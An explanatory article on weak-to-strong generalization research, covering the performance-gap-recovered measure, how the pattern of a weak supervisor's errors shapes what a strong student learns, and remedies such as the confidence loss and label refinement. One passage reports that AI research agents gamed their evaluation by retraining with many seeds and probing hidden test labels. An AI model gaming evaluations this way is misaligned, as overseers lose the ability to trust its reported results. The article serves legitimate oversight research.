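# Weak supervisors built to make systematic, human-like errors

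## How weak-to-strong experiments work, and why the kind of mistake matters

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable AI model learns from the answers of a less capable one and ends up better at the task than its teacher. AI safety researchers study it mainly as a stand-in for people trying to train and check AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers cannot yet observe that situation properly.

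Developers first train a chatbot's language model to predict enormous amounts of text, a phase called pretraining. They then adjust it by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare several responses to the same request and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and the developers train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. RLHF therefore depends on how well people can judge the responses. Someone who can tell a good summary from a bad one will supply useful comparisons. But *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, describes an imagined assistant that produces a million lines of complicated code, which a person must judge for safety and for whether it follows the user's intentions. That person can still state a preference, but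 it will often be mistaken, and nobody knows in advance whether a system that learns from such preferences will do what people want or only what looks right to them.

This is hard to test directly because it requires a task on which the AI system outperforms every available judge but someone still knows the right answers. Burns and colleagues got around the problem by replacing the human judge with a small model.

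### The three steps and the ratio

Researchers first create a weak supervisor by fine-tuning a small pretrained model (training it a little further for one particular task) on correct answers, called ground truth. The small model then answers new questions, and its answers, some of which are wrong, are the weak labels. Next, the researchers fine-tune a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the weak labels alone. They also fine-tune another copy of the large model on ground truth. This copy's score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do when trained on correct answers.

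The student usually lands somewhere between its supervisor and the ceiling. Performance gap recovered, or PGR, expresses where:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The student gains 15 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor has a negative score.

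PGR is a share of the gap, so a more accurate student can have a lower PGR. In a side experiment with photographs, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old image classifier that picks the right category 56.6% of the time, to label pictures for classifiers built on two newer vision models. With the less capable model, the student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 0.58. With the more capable one, it reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 0.42. The second student's PGR was lower because training on AlexNet's labels left more of its ability unused.

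### What ordinary fine-tuning recovered in 2023

Most of the experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, which share a general design and span seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. There were three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 standard language datasets, on ethics, common sense, sentiment and the like, recast as two-way choices. On these, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap after ordinary fine-tuning on labels from a model of about GPT-2's ability, but with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median was nearer a quarter.

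Results were weaker on chess puzzles. The PGR could exceed 0.4 when the student was not much larger than its supervisor, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, and for a given supervisor it fell as the student grew. The worst results came from reward modelling, where the task is to predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred. The students usually recovered about a tenth of the gap and almost never more than a fifth. This result is the most directly relevant to RLHF, because human judgment enters RLHF through the reward model. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

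These numbers date from December 2023 and describe models that have long since been overtaken, and even then simple changes improved the results. On the language tasks, it helped a lot to add a confidence loss, a training term that rewards the student for holding to its own confident answers. On reward modelling, it helped to train the student first on the text of the conversations, without the preferences. Combined with stopping training at the best point, this brought the PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4, but finding that point required ground truth, which a real overseer would not have.

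A student is trained to reproduce its labels, mistakes included, so with unlimited data and a perfect fit it would copy its supervisor exactly and the PGR would be zero. Burns and colleagues think students do better than their labels mainly because the large model has already learned most of what the task needs during pretraining, so the labels only have to indicate which of its abilities to use. For example, a model that can write complicated code presumably also has some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked.

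Their measurements partly fit this story. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. Students often agreed noticeably more than that, which means they shared some of their supervisors' mistakes. On reward modelling, when the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy tended to rise and then drop before it had finished one pass through the training data, as it began to fit the supervisor's errors. But larger students copied fewer of these errors than smaller ones, the opposite of what one would expect from models with more capacity to copy.

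Later theory mostly credits the student with an advantage over the teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), which questions whether such an advantage is necessary, lists the usual candidates: the student can represent more, its training penalises complicated fits more heavily or differently, or its training ends before it has learned the teacher's errors. Especially in the last case, the student gains by not copying some of the teacher's errors, so it matters a good deal which errors those are.

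### Where the measure stands in 2026

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported a much higher PGR on the kind of task that had gone worst in 2023. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem as researchers. They proposed methods, ran the training and posted their findings to a shared forum. The supervisor and the student were both small open models, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and Qwen3-4B-Base, and the main task was to predict preferences between chat responses. Two of the human authors first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and got a PGR of 0.23 at best. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and a combined 800 hours of work. Computing and model use cost about $18,000.

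That is nearly the whole gap, but the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set became what Wen and colleagues call a validation set (data to tune against). Results on other tasks were uneven. Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), gives the best method a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code. The code score is still double what the human-tuned methods achieved. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made results worse on code.

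Wen and colleagues also tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger commercial model. The gain was half a point, within the noise. Anthropic's announcement called this method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, so the 0.97 method seems never to have been tried at that scale. They suspect that they failed to get a usable signal from the larger model, since they tried only one simple way of asking it which response was better. They may be right, but the same result would be expected if the methods relied on peculiarities of the small models and datasets on which the agents developed them, and Wen and colleagues grant that the methods tend to do this.

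Others have come close to the ceiling by training the student only on selected weak labels. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network to estimate, from the weak teacher's internal activations, whether each of the teacher's answers is right, and then trains the student only on the answers that score best. In one comparison, the teacher gets 43.1% on general-knowledge questions and the student gets 73.8% before training. Training on random weak labels brings the student to 74.7%, filtered ones to 80.9%, and ground truth to 81.2%.

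Uzunoğlu and colleagues report these results as "recovery" of 12% and 96%. These figures aren't comparable to PGR, because recovery measures improvement over the untrained student, whereas PGR measures improvement over the supervisor. Computed from the same accuracies, PGR is 0.83 with the random labels, but the untrained student would already score 0.81. A high PGR can therefore reflect a student that was far ahead of its supervisor before training, so recovery, the stricter measure, is more informative here.

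The method also takes the teacher's activations as input, which a human overseer could hardly provide. The small network learns from questions with known answers. These may come from a different dataset but should share the same format; the network's estimates get worse when it moves from multiple-choice questions to chess.

In all of this work, including the experiment that produced the 0.97 result, the supervisor's mistakes were whatever mistakes a small language model happens to make. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, extends the automated approach to ten faults that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and flattery. The paper distinguishes these from scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot reliably check, because with a benchmark a fix can be tested objectively, without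 relying on fallible human judgment.

### Small models do not err like people

Burns and colleagues warned that the errors weak models make today may differ from the errors people will make when they try to supervise something more capable. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they will have learned from huge amounts of human writing. A large model has had no comparable practice at predicting a small model's errors. If copying the supervisor is harder in the experiment than in reality, the experiment makes weak supervision look better than it is, and Burns and colleagues thought this might have inflated their results. They cite earlier theoretical work that calls the feared outcome a "human simulator", a system that gives the answer a person would give even when it has a better one.

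Their second reservation is that the student may have found it unusually easy to produce human-level answers in the language tasks, because its pretraining text contains plenty of such answers to similar questions. Superhuman knowledge might be harder to draw out. The photograph experiment partly addresses this, since the vision models had seen no category labels during pretraining and the students still beat AlexNet by a clear margin. It doesn't address the first reservation, because AlexNet doesn't make human-like mistakes either. One remedy Burns and colleagues suggested is to have third-graders supply the labels.

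### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

An examiner marking school papers can make several kinds of mistake. If she writes 67 instead of 76 for a candidate's total, the error is *random*, because nothing about the paper would have let anyone predict it. Over thousands of papers, such slips affect good and bad answers alike, so someone who studied all the marks could still work out what a good answer looks like.

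Now suppose she learned the wrong date for a treaty at school. Every candidate who gives the right date loses the mark. Her error is *systematic* because it recurs on a recognisable kind of question. It doesn't average out over a larger number of marked papers, and the more of them next year's candidates study, the more surely they learn the wrong date.

An *exploitable* error is one that the party being judged can cause on purpose. If the examiner gives extra credit for long and confident answers, her marks are only somewhat off until the candidates notice. Then they pad their answers, and her marks drift away from what they know. The error was systematic from the start, but now the candidates have a reason and a means to trigger it. RLHF creates the same situation when developers train a chatbot to get high scores from an imperfect reward model. Burns and colleagues did not carry out that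 step, and they list it among the things still to test.

Anthropic's study contains an unplanned example, though the evaluation was exploited by automated researchers, not by a strong student with a weak teacher. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct and told the student model to pick it, bypassing the teacher. Agents also retrained with many random seeds (the arbitrary starting numbers for a training run) and kept whichever run scored best, so luck counted as progress. They also worked out hidden test labels by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. Retraining with many seeds is the most instructive case because it exploited chance variation, and random error is harmless only if whoever is being judged cannot keep retrying until they get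 a lucky score.

A supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to what its student will learn. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this in a simplified setting where the student and supervisors predict numbers and the student is a linear model. Training removes the part of the supervisors' error that the student cannot represent, and the student inherits the rest. In two cases they construct, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6, worse than its supervisors, in the other. The only difference is that the larger part of the supervisors' error is outside what the student can represent in the first case and inside it in the second. The proof covers linear learners and does not carry over directly to fine-tuning a whole language model. It does show that there is no general way to predict the student's performance from the supervisor's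 error rate alone, and Burns and colleagues' trials with artificially corrupted labels suggest the same.

If the pattern of mistakes matters this much, and small models have the wrong pattern, experimenters can build the right one into the supervisor. They then know where the errors are, which nobody does with a natural supervisor, and can check whether the student has learned them. But someone still has to guess what human error will look like, and four guesses recur. The simplest is that people judge easy questions well and hard ones badly. Another is that they rely on a cue that often accompanies a good answer but doesn't make it good, as length or fluency might. A third is that they hold a fixed misconception, a false rule that the supervisor applies every time, as the examiner does with her treaty. The student then can't detect the false rule from inconsistencies in the labels.

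All of these can be built into a set of labels before the student is trained. The fourth, a weakness for persuasive arguments, depends on what the model being judged writes, so it cannot be built in beforehand. Studying it requires a simulated judge that reads the arguments and is sometimes persuaded by the wrong one.

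## Equally accurate supervisors with different patterns of error

With enough training data, a flexible student learns to give each kind of question the label its supervisor gives most often. If the supervisor is wrong 30% of the time on some kind of question, the student learns to give the right label every time. If the supervisor is wrong more than half the time, the student learns to give the wrong label every time. How the supervisor's mistakes are spread across kinds of question can therefore matter more than how many there are.

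### Four supervisors that are right 70% of the time

Suppose a large model trained on correct labels would answer every question in a true-or-false set correctly, so the strong ceiling is 100%. A supervisor that flips 30% of its labels at random has the same error rate on every kind of question. The correct label is therefore the more common one for each kind, and the student scores 100%. It recovers all 30 points between the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling, for a PGR of 1.

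Another supervisor can be just as accurate but always get the same 30% of the questions wrong, such as every question on one subject. Its labels on that subject include no right answers to outweigh the wrong ones, so the student learns the errors along with everything else and scores 70%, a PGR of 0.

Most supervisors presumably make both systematic and random errors. If a supervisor is always wrong on the same 10% of questions, it must also be wrong at random on about 22% of the rest (roughly 20% of all questions) to reach a 30% error rate. The student averages out the random mistakes and keeps the fixed ones. It scores 90%, which recovers 20 of the 30 points between the supervisor's accuracy and a perfect score, for a PGR of 0.67.

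Unpredictable errors can also do harm. Suppose the supervisor is wrong 60% of the time on half of the questions and always right on the other half, so its overall accuracy is 70%. On the first half, the wrong label is more common, so the student learns to give it every time. The student's overall accuracy is then 50%, and its PGR is −0.67.

| How the supervisor errs (30% in total) | Student's accuracy | Student agrees with supervisor | PGR |
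|---|---|---|---|
| At random on 30% of every kind of question | 100% | 70% | 1 |
| Always on a fixed 30% | 70% | 100% | 0 |
| Always on 10%, at random on 22% of the rest | 90% | 80% | 0.67 |
| 60% of the time on one half, never on the other | 50% | 80% | −0.67 |

With a ceiling of 100%, the PGR is 1 − s/e, where e is the share of labels that are wrong and s is the share of questions on which the supervisor is wrong more than half the time. Each of those questions accounts for more than half an error on average, so s is less than 2e. A student with a 70% accurate supervisor can therefore have an accuracy anywhere from just over 40% to 100%.

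The agreement column is hard to interpret by itself, because the last two students in the table both agree with their supervisors 80% of the time but differ by 40 points in accuracy. On the questions the supervisor got wrong, the student with a PGR of 0.67 agrees a third of the time, and the one with −0.67 agrees every time. Burns and colleagues measured agreement both on all questions and on only those the supervisor got wrong.

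Statisticians have proved versions of the majority rule. According to *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018), a classifier that becomes as good as possible at predicting noisy labels also becomes as good as possible at predicting the true ones, provided that every label has the same chance of being wrong and that chance is below one-half. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives a similar guarantee for labels whose chance of being wrong varies by input.

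### Where real training departs from the rule

The rule assumes that questions come in kinds and that the student sees plenty of each. Most real questions appear only once, and the student has to work out which ones belong together. A small language model usually gives the same answer when asked the same question twice, so its errors aren't random like coin tosses. They look random only to a student that can't find the pattern. Whether an error averages out therefore depends on the student as much as on the supervisor. Burns and colleagues conjecture that if two large models are equally good at a task, the one that is better at imitating the supervisor will learn worse from it, at least under ordinary fine-tuning.

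Real students also train briefly, and they start with knowledge from pretraining. On the language tasks they went through the data twice. Short training helps by leaving less time to learn a supervisor's pattern of error, but hurts by providing fewer examples with which to average out noise. Pretraining mostly helps, because a model that already tends towards the right answer needs a good deal of contrary evidence to give it up. The majority rule can't predict how much, so that has to be measured.

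Finally, students have limited flexibility, which affects which of the teacher's errors they inherit. For a teacher and a student that both do linear regression with very many variables, *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds, much as Li and Cai do, that the student inherits the teacher's error one for one in the directions it has learned and filters out the teacher's noise in the others. Whatever the teacher cannot represent at all limits how well the student can do, because matching the teacher's labels requires the student to discard information it could have learned. The majority rule for true-or-false questions is similar, in that the student inherits errors that are predictable from the question and filters out the others.

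### Errors that the student can and cannot predict

Burns and colleagues' simplest test used SciQ, a dataset of science questions. They fed the questions through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally for each question. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the answer from these numbers. The weak supervisor was a probe that used only some of the numbers, for example the first few hundred, and the student was a probe that used all of them. The student could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra numbers, so the setup guaranteed that the supervisor's mistakes were predictable.

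The supervisors were trained on 10,000 questions and labelled 13,000 others to train the student. The student was barely more accurate than its supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor far more often than the supervisor was right, which means it had copied the supervisor's errors. Agreement did not quite reach 100%, which Burns and colleagues attribute to the limited data and a mild penalty on complicated fits.

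For comparison, the student was also trained on correct answers, with enough of them flipped at random to match each supervisor's accuracy. Nothing in the questions could predict which of these labels were wrong, and this time the student was much more accurate than its labels.

In a third version, they took the labels of a probe given 300 numbers and flipped some of the labels at random. The student, which was given everything, recovered roughly the accuracy of the 300-number probe. This is the supervisor in the table that is always wrong on some questions and randomly wrong on others. The random errors averaged out, and the probe's own errors stayed. The result also shows how a PGR can mislead. The added flips lower the accuracy of the labels but barely change the student's accuracy, so the student appears to improve on its supervisor when it has only undone the added noise.

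Burns and colleagues got a similar result when they added random noise to the weak labels to try to improve training. The noise made the labels harder to imitate, especially early on, but the student did no better. A loss function that other researchers had designed to withstand noisy labels did not help either.

These probe experiments are easy to interpret because the student's ability to copy is known in advance, but this also makes them artificial. A probe has no pretraining of its own that could keep it from fitting a wrong label.

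### Six sets of labels with one error rate

Burns and colleagues went on to the standard language datasets and built several sets of labels for each, all exactly as accurate as a particular weak model. The weak model's own labels were the baseline. For the other sets, they started from the correct answers and flipped as many as the weak model had got wrong, choosing them in five ways:

- at random;
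- the longest prompts, counted in characters;
- the shortest prompts;
- the questions on which the ceiling model was least confident;
- the questions that the ceiling model answered correctly with the most confidence.

Prompt length is unrelated to whether an answer is right, but any language model can detect it, so "give the opposite answer if the prompt is long" is an easy rule to learn. Errors on the ceiling model's least confident questions should do less damage, since the student would have got many of those wrong anyway. The last set is close to an attack because the labels are wrong on the questions the large model knows best.

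Burns and colleagues present the results as one plot per dataset and report that generalization "can vary wildly" between label sets of the same accuracy. They add that one can always choose errors from which a student will learn well, such as random flips, but that such errors reveal little about human supervision. The experiment shows that, for pretrained models on ordinary language tasks, accuracy alone doesn't determine the outcome, but it leaves open which of the six sets a human supervisor would most resemble. Also, every label in the chosen group is wrong in each constructed set, and people are rarely that consistent.

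On three of the datasets, Burns and colleagues also tracked how often the student and supervisor agreed during training. With labels from a weak model, the student often generalized well at first and then began to learn the weak model's errors. When the errors were on the longest prompts, the student began to learn them much sooner. When the errors were random, the student often kept improving throughout training, because it learned the signal in the labels without learning the mistakes.

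This matters for early stopping, which means ending training before the student fits its labels too closely. Early stopping works only if the student learns the task faster than it learns the errors. The student takes some time to learn a weak model's errors, but very little to learn an error tied to something as obvious as length. If human errors are as easy to spot as length is, early stopping will not help much.

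### The confidence loss

The remedy that worked best on the language tasks was the confidence loss. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy, a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities, between the student's answer and the weak label. Burns and colleagues added a second term that measures the distance between the student's answer and a hardened version of the same answer:

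L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

Here f(x) and f_w(x) are the probabilities that the student and the supervisor assign to "correct" for question x. The hardened answer f̂_t(x) is 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. For each training batch, t is set so that f(x) is above it for exactly half of the examples, because the datasets contain equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. The weight α rises steadily from 0 over the first fifth of training and stops at 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

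The same loss is a single cross-entropy with a blended target, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x). Suppose the student assigns a probability of 0.9 and the supervisor assigns 0.2. Under ordinary training the target is 0.2, so the student moves towards the supervisor's answer. If the threshold is below 0.9, f̂_t(x) is 1. With α at 0.75, the target is then 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, and the student's prediction barely changes. With α at 0.5 the target is 0.6, so the student becomes less confident but its answer stays the same.

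The second term doesn't depend on whether the student's answer is right, so it protects a correct answer from a wrong label and a wrong answer from a correct label equally well. It helps on balance only when the student is right more often than its supervisor on the questions where they disagree. That seems to have been the case on most of the language tasks, where a very capable model had a very weak supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning with smaller students, and it helped little or did harm where supervisor and student were close in size, or where larger models did worse on a dataset even with correct labels.

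The gain came about because the confidence loss reduced the student's agreement with the supervisor mainly where the supervisor was wrong. In a handful of cases the student agreed with the true answers more often than with the labels it had trained on. The choice of when to stop training also mattered less with the confidence loss. When the gap between the models was large, using the true answers instead of the weak labels to choose the stopping point raised PGR by about 15 percentage points for ordinary fine-tuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

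A weakness of the schedule is that the student mostly follows the weak labels during the first fifth of training, when it needs them to learn what the task is. An error it learns during that time, as it might with long prompts, can appear among its own answers by the time α is high, and the second term reinforces it from then on. This doesn't always happen, since Burns and colleagues report that the loss still helps against some errors that are easy to imitate. The method also requires knowing roughly how many answers of each type to expect, which is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers.

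Later theory partly supports the idea that confidence helps. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proves that, roughly, the student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the amount by which the two disagree, plus a leftover term. When cross-entropy measures the error, the student's uncertainty also raises this bound, so a more confident student has a better guarantee. The leftover term is zero when the student's predictions match an average over all the teachers that could have produced that student. Averaging cancels mistakes that vary from teacher to teacher, but not mistakes they all share.

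Xu and colleagues approximated the average by fine-tuning copies of one small model on separate portions of the data and pooling their predictions. Students of the pooled teachers had a lower test loss, mostly because they had less variance, the part of the error that differs between training runs. But bias, the part that persists across runs, was much larger than variance in these experiments. Larger students had less bias.

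They also compared the confidence loss with plain training on two sets of preferences between chat responses. On preferences about helpfulness, the confidence loss was better for all six pairs of models, by 0.04 to 1.7 percentage points. On preferences about harmlessness, it was worse for five of the six, by less than half a point. These effects are small compared with the gain on the language tasks. The models were also smaller, from GPT-2 up to Qwen-14B, so the comparison did not test the large gaps between supervisor and student where the method had done best.

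Their own variant did better than both in most of the pairs. It switches to reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of label and prediction, on the examples where the teacher is least sure. Ordinary cross-entropy gives almost no training signal when the label is close to 50%. Reverse cross-entropy still trains the student towards the answer the teacher rates more likely, and in one test it kept accuracy high even with labels compressed to almost exactly 50%. The largest gain over plain training was from 66.0% to 69.2%, for a 14-billion-parameter student. But the method assumes that the answer the teacher rates more likely is usually right. On questions where a teacher is unsure and usually wrong, it is likely to amplify the mistake.

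### A student that can read the supervisor's answer

Burns and colleagues also tested what happens when imitation is as easy as possible. They added to every prompt a sentence in which the speaker gives the supervisor's verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", as an opinion and asks what the model thinks. The student could then match the supervisor's labels perfectly by repeating the verdict.

Almost all of the benefit disappeared. Ordinary fine-tuning had an average PGR of 0.002 ± 0.003 across the tasks, compared with about 0.2 without the extra sentence. With the confidence loss, the average was 0.046 ± 0.108, compared with about 0.8.

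In this set-up every error is predictable, including those that would otherwise count as random. Even the supervisor that flips 30% of its labels by chance would leave its student at 70%, because the student no longer has to guess which labels were flipped. The confidence loss helps little for a related reason. It protects the student's own answers from the labels, but early in training the student can lower its loss fastest by repeating the verdict in the prompt, and its own answers then become the supervisor's. The wide spread around 0.046 suggests that the confidence loss still produced real gains on several tasks, presumably where the student knew the task well enough to compete with the verdict.

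No real supervisor writes its verdict into the question, and Burns and colleagues present this as an extreme version of the problem. But a student that could reliably predict a supervisor's verdict from the question alone would be in much the same position. The practical issue is how reliably a capable model would predict a human supervisor's verdicts this way.

### Whether larger students will copy human errors less

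The most reassuring result that Burns and colleagues reported was that larger students copied their supervisors less. They found this on the language tasks, chess and reward modelling. On the language tasks, the trend was strongest on the questions that the supervisor got wrong, and it held whether they measured verdicts or probabilities. Early stopping did not cause it. Earlier work on knowledge distillation, in which one model trains on another's predictions, had similarly found that models have surprising trouble reproducing each other's predictions even when they are large enough to do so.

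That may not continue with human supervisors, since large models have been trained far more to predict people than to predict small models. If it did, weak supervision would become easier as AI systems improved.

*HACHIMI-II* (2026) provides some evidence on how well models can learn human mistakes. It describes a model trained on records of real students to simulate them. In two collections of dialogues, the model reproduced 31.5% and 56.5% of the real students' errors, which was 1.8 and 5.1 times the rate of the best alternative. An error counted as reproduced only if it matched on three separate labels for its structure. Asking a model to play a student without that training worked badly. On one dataset, real students in the weakest third answered 74% of questions correctly and those in the strongest third 93%. The trained model's simulated students scored 74% and 92%, while the role-played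 students scored 50% in every third.

A language model doesn't seem to reproduce particular people's mistakes on request, despite all the human writing in its pretraining. But it can learn many of them from training data that contains those mistakes, and a large set of labels from a human supervisor is that kind of data. However, the experiment was about simulating learners, and it didn't use the students' answers to train a more capable model for another purpose.

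A model may also take on an error more easily if it already makes it occasionally. *ErrOPD* (2026) examines on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and a teacher model scores them. Within 42 training steps, every version of a Qwen3 student that already made a certain error in at least 0.11% of its samples came to make it at least half as often as the teacher. A student that did not make the error at the start did not pick it up. The change was sharp, with a threshold between 0.05% and 0.11% for this student and between 0.09% and 0.33% for another. With this method a student gets feedback only on what it writes, so the teacher cannot reinforce an error that the student never makes.

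Starting without the teacher's error did not always keep the student from learning it. The same work built a student that often ran past the end of a list but never stopped too early, and gave it a teacher with the opposite habit. Training with this teacher fixed the overruns but also taught the student to stop too early. A teacher that did not stop early fixed the overruns just as well without introducing early stopping.

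Fine-tuning on weak labels is different because the student sees the errors from the first step, so a clean start should protect it less. But if a similar threshold applies there, small-model errors and human errors fall on different sides of it. A small model's odd mistakes may be almost absent from a large model's own answers, while common human mistakes probably appear there at a rate well over a tenth of a percent, since the model learned to write from people who make them. On this evidence, the downward trend in copying that Burns and colleagues found may not hold for human-like errors.

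### Choosing a supervisor by what the student inherits

If equally accurate supervisors can produce such different students, a developer choosing among them needs a criterion other than accuracy. Li and Cai derive one for a linear student and squared error. In their main case, the student's error is the sum of two parts. The first is the error that would remain even with correct labels, because the student cannot represent the truth exactly. The second is the share of the supervisor's error that the student can represent.

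This explains the paper's example in which supervisors with the same average error produce students with errors of 3 and 6. The figures fit a floor of 2 and a supervisor error of 5, made up of a large component of 4 and a small one of 1. A student that filters out the large component has an error of 2 + 1 = 3, and one that filters out the small component has an error of 2 + 4 = 6. The student beats its supervisor only when the component it filters out is larger than the floor, which is true of 4 but not of 1.

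When several supervisors label the same data, a common method weights each one according to its own errors. Li and Cai prove that these weights can be arbitrarily worse for the student than the best ones, measured by the student's error above the floor. This typically happens when a supervisor makes large errors that the student would have filtered out anyway. The common method gives that supervisor almost no weight, although the student should rely on it.

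In a simulation, Li and Cai measured how well the ranking of supervisors by accuracy matched their ranking by value to the student. The rank correlation was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they had structure. The simulated supervisors were built for the study, so these numbers illustrate the theory but do not measure real supervisors. Li and Cai leave open whether the mismatch is as bad in practice.

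Checking the supervisors against each other doesn't solve the problem. Their disagreements show how their errors differ but don't reveal the errors they all share, which also affect which weighting is best. Li and Cai give an example with two supervisors and two possible truths. Everything a developer could observe without correct answers, including the trained students' predictions, is the same under both truths. Under one truth, the first supervisor's student does worse than its supervisor and the second supervisor's student does better. Under the other, the reverse is true. Any procedure that works without correct answers must therefore be wrong about which student does better than its supervisor at least half the time under one of the two truths.

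A few correct answers help a lot, however. The expected loss from choosing imperfect weights falls in proportion to the number of correct answers available. It grows with the number of quantities left undetermined, which is at most one fewer than the number of supervisors. With five supervisors, a developer has at most four quantities to estimate, however large the student is.

This is useful for a developer who could check a small sample at great expense. It is less useful for tasks where nobody can check anything, which weak-to-strong experiments are meant to represent. The result also holds only for linear students, such as a probe on fixed activations.

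### Letting the strong model correct the labels first

Another option is to have the strong model repair the labels before it trains on them. In label refinement, developers show the strong model some questions with the weak supervisor's answers, ask it a further question and use its reply as the new label. The weak answers hint at what kind of answer is wanted, and the strong model uses its own ability to produce one.

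In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) treat a language model as a mixture of several ways of answering, which they call concepts, such as a desirable persona and an undesirable one. In their framework, aligning the model changes how often it uses each concept but not the quality of its answers within each. The weak supervisor has already been aligned, so its answers indicate which concepts are wanted, but they are worse than those the strong model would give.

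Within this framework, direct training on weak labels never reaches the target, however much data there is, because the student fits the supervisor's flawed answers. Refinement avoids this problem because the strong model writes the new labels in its own way. It fails earlier, when the strong model has to infer from the examples which concept the supervisor was using. The strong model will give some weight to wrong concepts unless the supervisor's answers would be impossible under them. This weight is small when the concepts look very different from each other, but it can be large when the supervisor's errors have made its answers unlike what the strong model would expect for the right concept.

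Refinement therefore handles errors that make an answer clumsy or incomplete, but it has trouble with errors that make one kind of answer resemble another. It would be easy to refine a supervisor with poor grammar and sound intentions, but not one whose mistakes look like a deliberate preference for something else.

Somerstep and colleagues also describe a procedure that does reach the target. It identifies the separate concepts in the strong model's answers and in the weak labels, then pairs each weak concept with the nearest strong one. The final model takes the concept proportions from the weak labels and the answers from the strong model. They describe the procedure as idealised and probably impractical for tasks like mathematical reasoning. They use it to show a gap between current methods and what the data would allow.

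Two experiments accompany the theory. In the first, on grade-school maths problems, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weak models' answers. Refinement did better, but not as well as training on answers from a capable model. In the second, GPT-4o-mini had to learn a persona from the weak labels of four small models. Direct training made its answers less accurate, while refinement preserved accuracy but did not fully transfer the persona. A simplified version of the matching procedure sorted the strong model's own answers into clusters and trained on the cluster nearest to the weak data. This preserved accuracy and transferred the persona.

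Somerstep and colleagues call the persona test a toy. The two personas are easy to tell apart, and the proof depends on this. It requires each concept, as the weak supervisor expresses it, to be closer to its own counterpart than to any other. A supervisor with a strong enough systematic error would break that condition, and the procedure would then match its labels to the wrong concept.

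## Supervisors that fail on hard questions

Someone who marks school arithmetic almost perfectly may do little better than chance when marking university proofs. Burns and colleagues describe doing well on easy questions and poorly on hard ones as a natural kind of systematic error. This error matters a great deal for overseeing a system more capable than its overseers, because the system is most useful on the tasks they find hard.

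Errors on hard questions can be random or systematic. Sometimes people have no idea and guess. A guess on a true-or-false question is right half the time, and nothing in the question predicts which guesses are wrong, so the student learns nothing from the labels. On other hard questions, many people give the same wrong answer. For example, when told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. If most labels on such questions are wrong in the same way, the student learns to give the tempting answer.

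Under the majority rule, a small difference in a supervisor's accuracy on hard questions can decide whether its student learns to answer them correctly. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and two supervisors are each right on 70% overall. The first is right on 85% of the easy questions and 55% of the hard ones, and its student can reach 100%. The second is right on 95% of the easy questions and 45% of the hard ones, and its student ends at 50% because that student learns the wrong answer to every hard question. In real training, the change around 50% supervisor accuracy on hard questions is less abrupt.

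A student has to recognise hard questions to fail only where its supervisor fails, and large models can do this to some extent. Burns and colleagues had GPT-4 rank problems by difficulty from MATH, a set of competition problems that people have graded from 1 to 5, and its rankings agreed fairly well with the human grades. Without memorising particular mistakes, a student with this ability could learn to answer questions that look easy correctly and ones that look hard as a person would, and its supervisor would find nothing wrong.

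### Leaving the hard questions in or out

A developer who suspects that a supervisor is unreliable on hard questions can keep its labels for those questions in the training set, or discard them and train only on easy questions. If the developer keeps them, the student trains on the kind of question that matters most, but with many wrong labels. Burns and colleagues created an extreme case by flipping the ceiling model's least confident answers, though those questions were hard for the strong model and not necessarily for its supervisor.

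If the developer discards the hard questions, the remaining labels are nearly all correct, but the student trains only on easy ones. The developer then relies on easy-to-hard generalization, meaning that what the student learns on easy questions also works on hard ones. It may not, because a shortcut that works on every easy question can fail on harder ones. Someone also has to sort the questions, and a supervisor who is confident in a tempting wrong answer will classify the question as easy.

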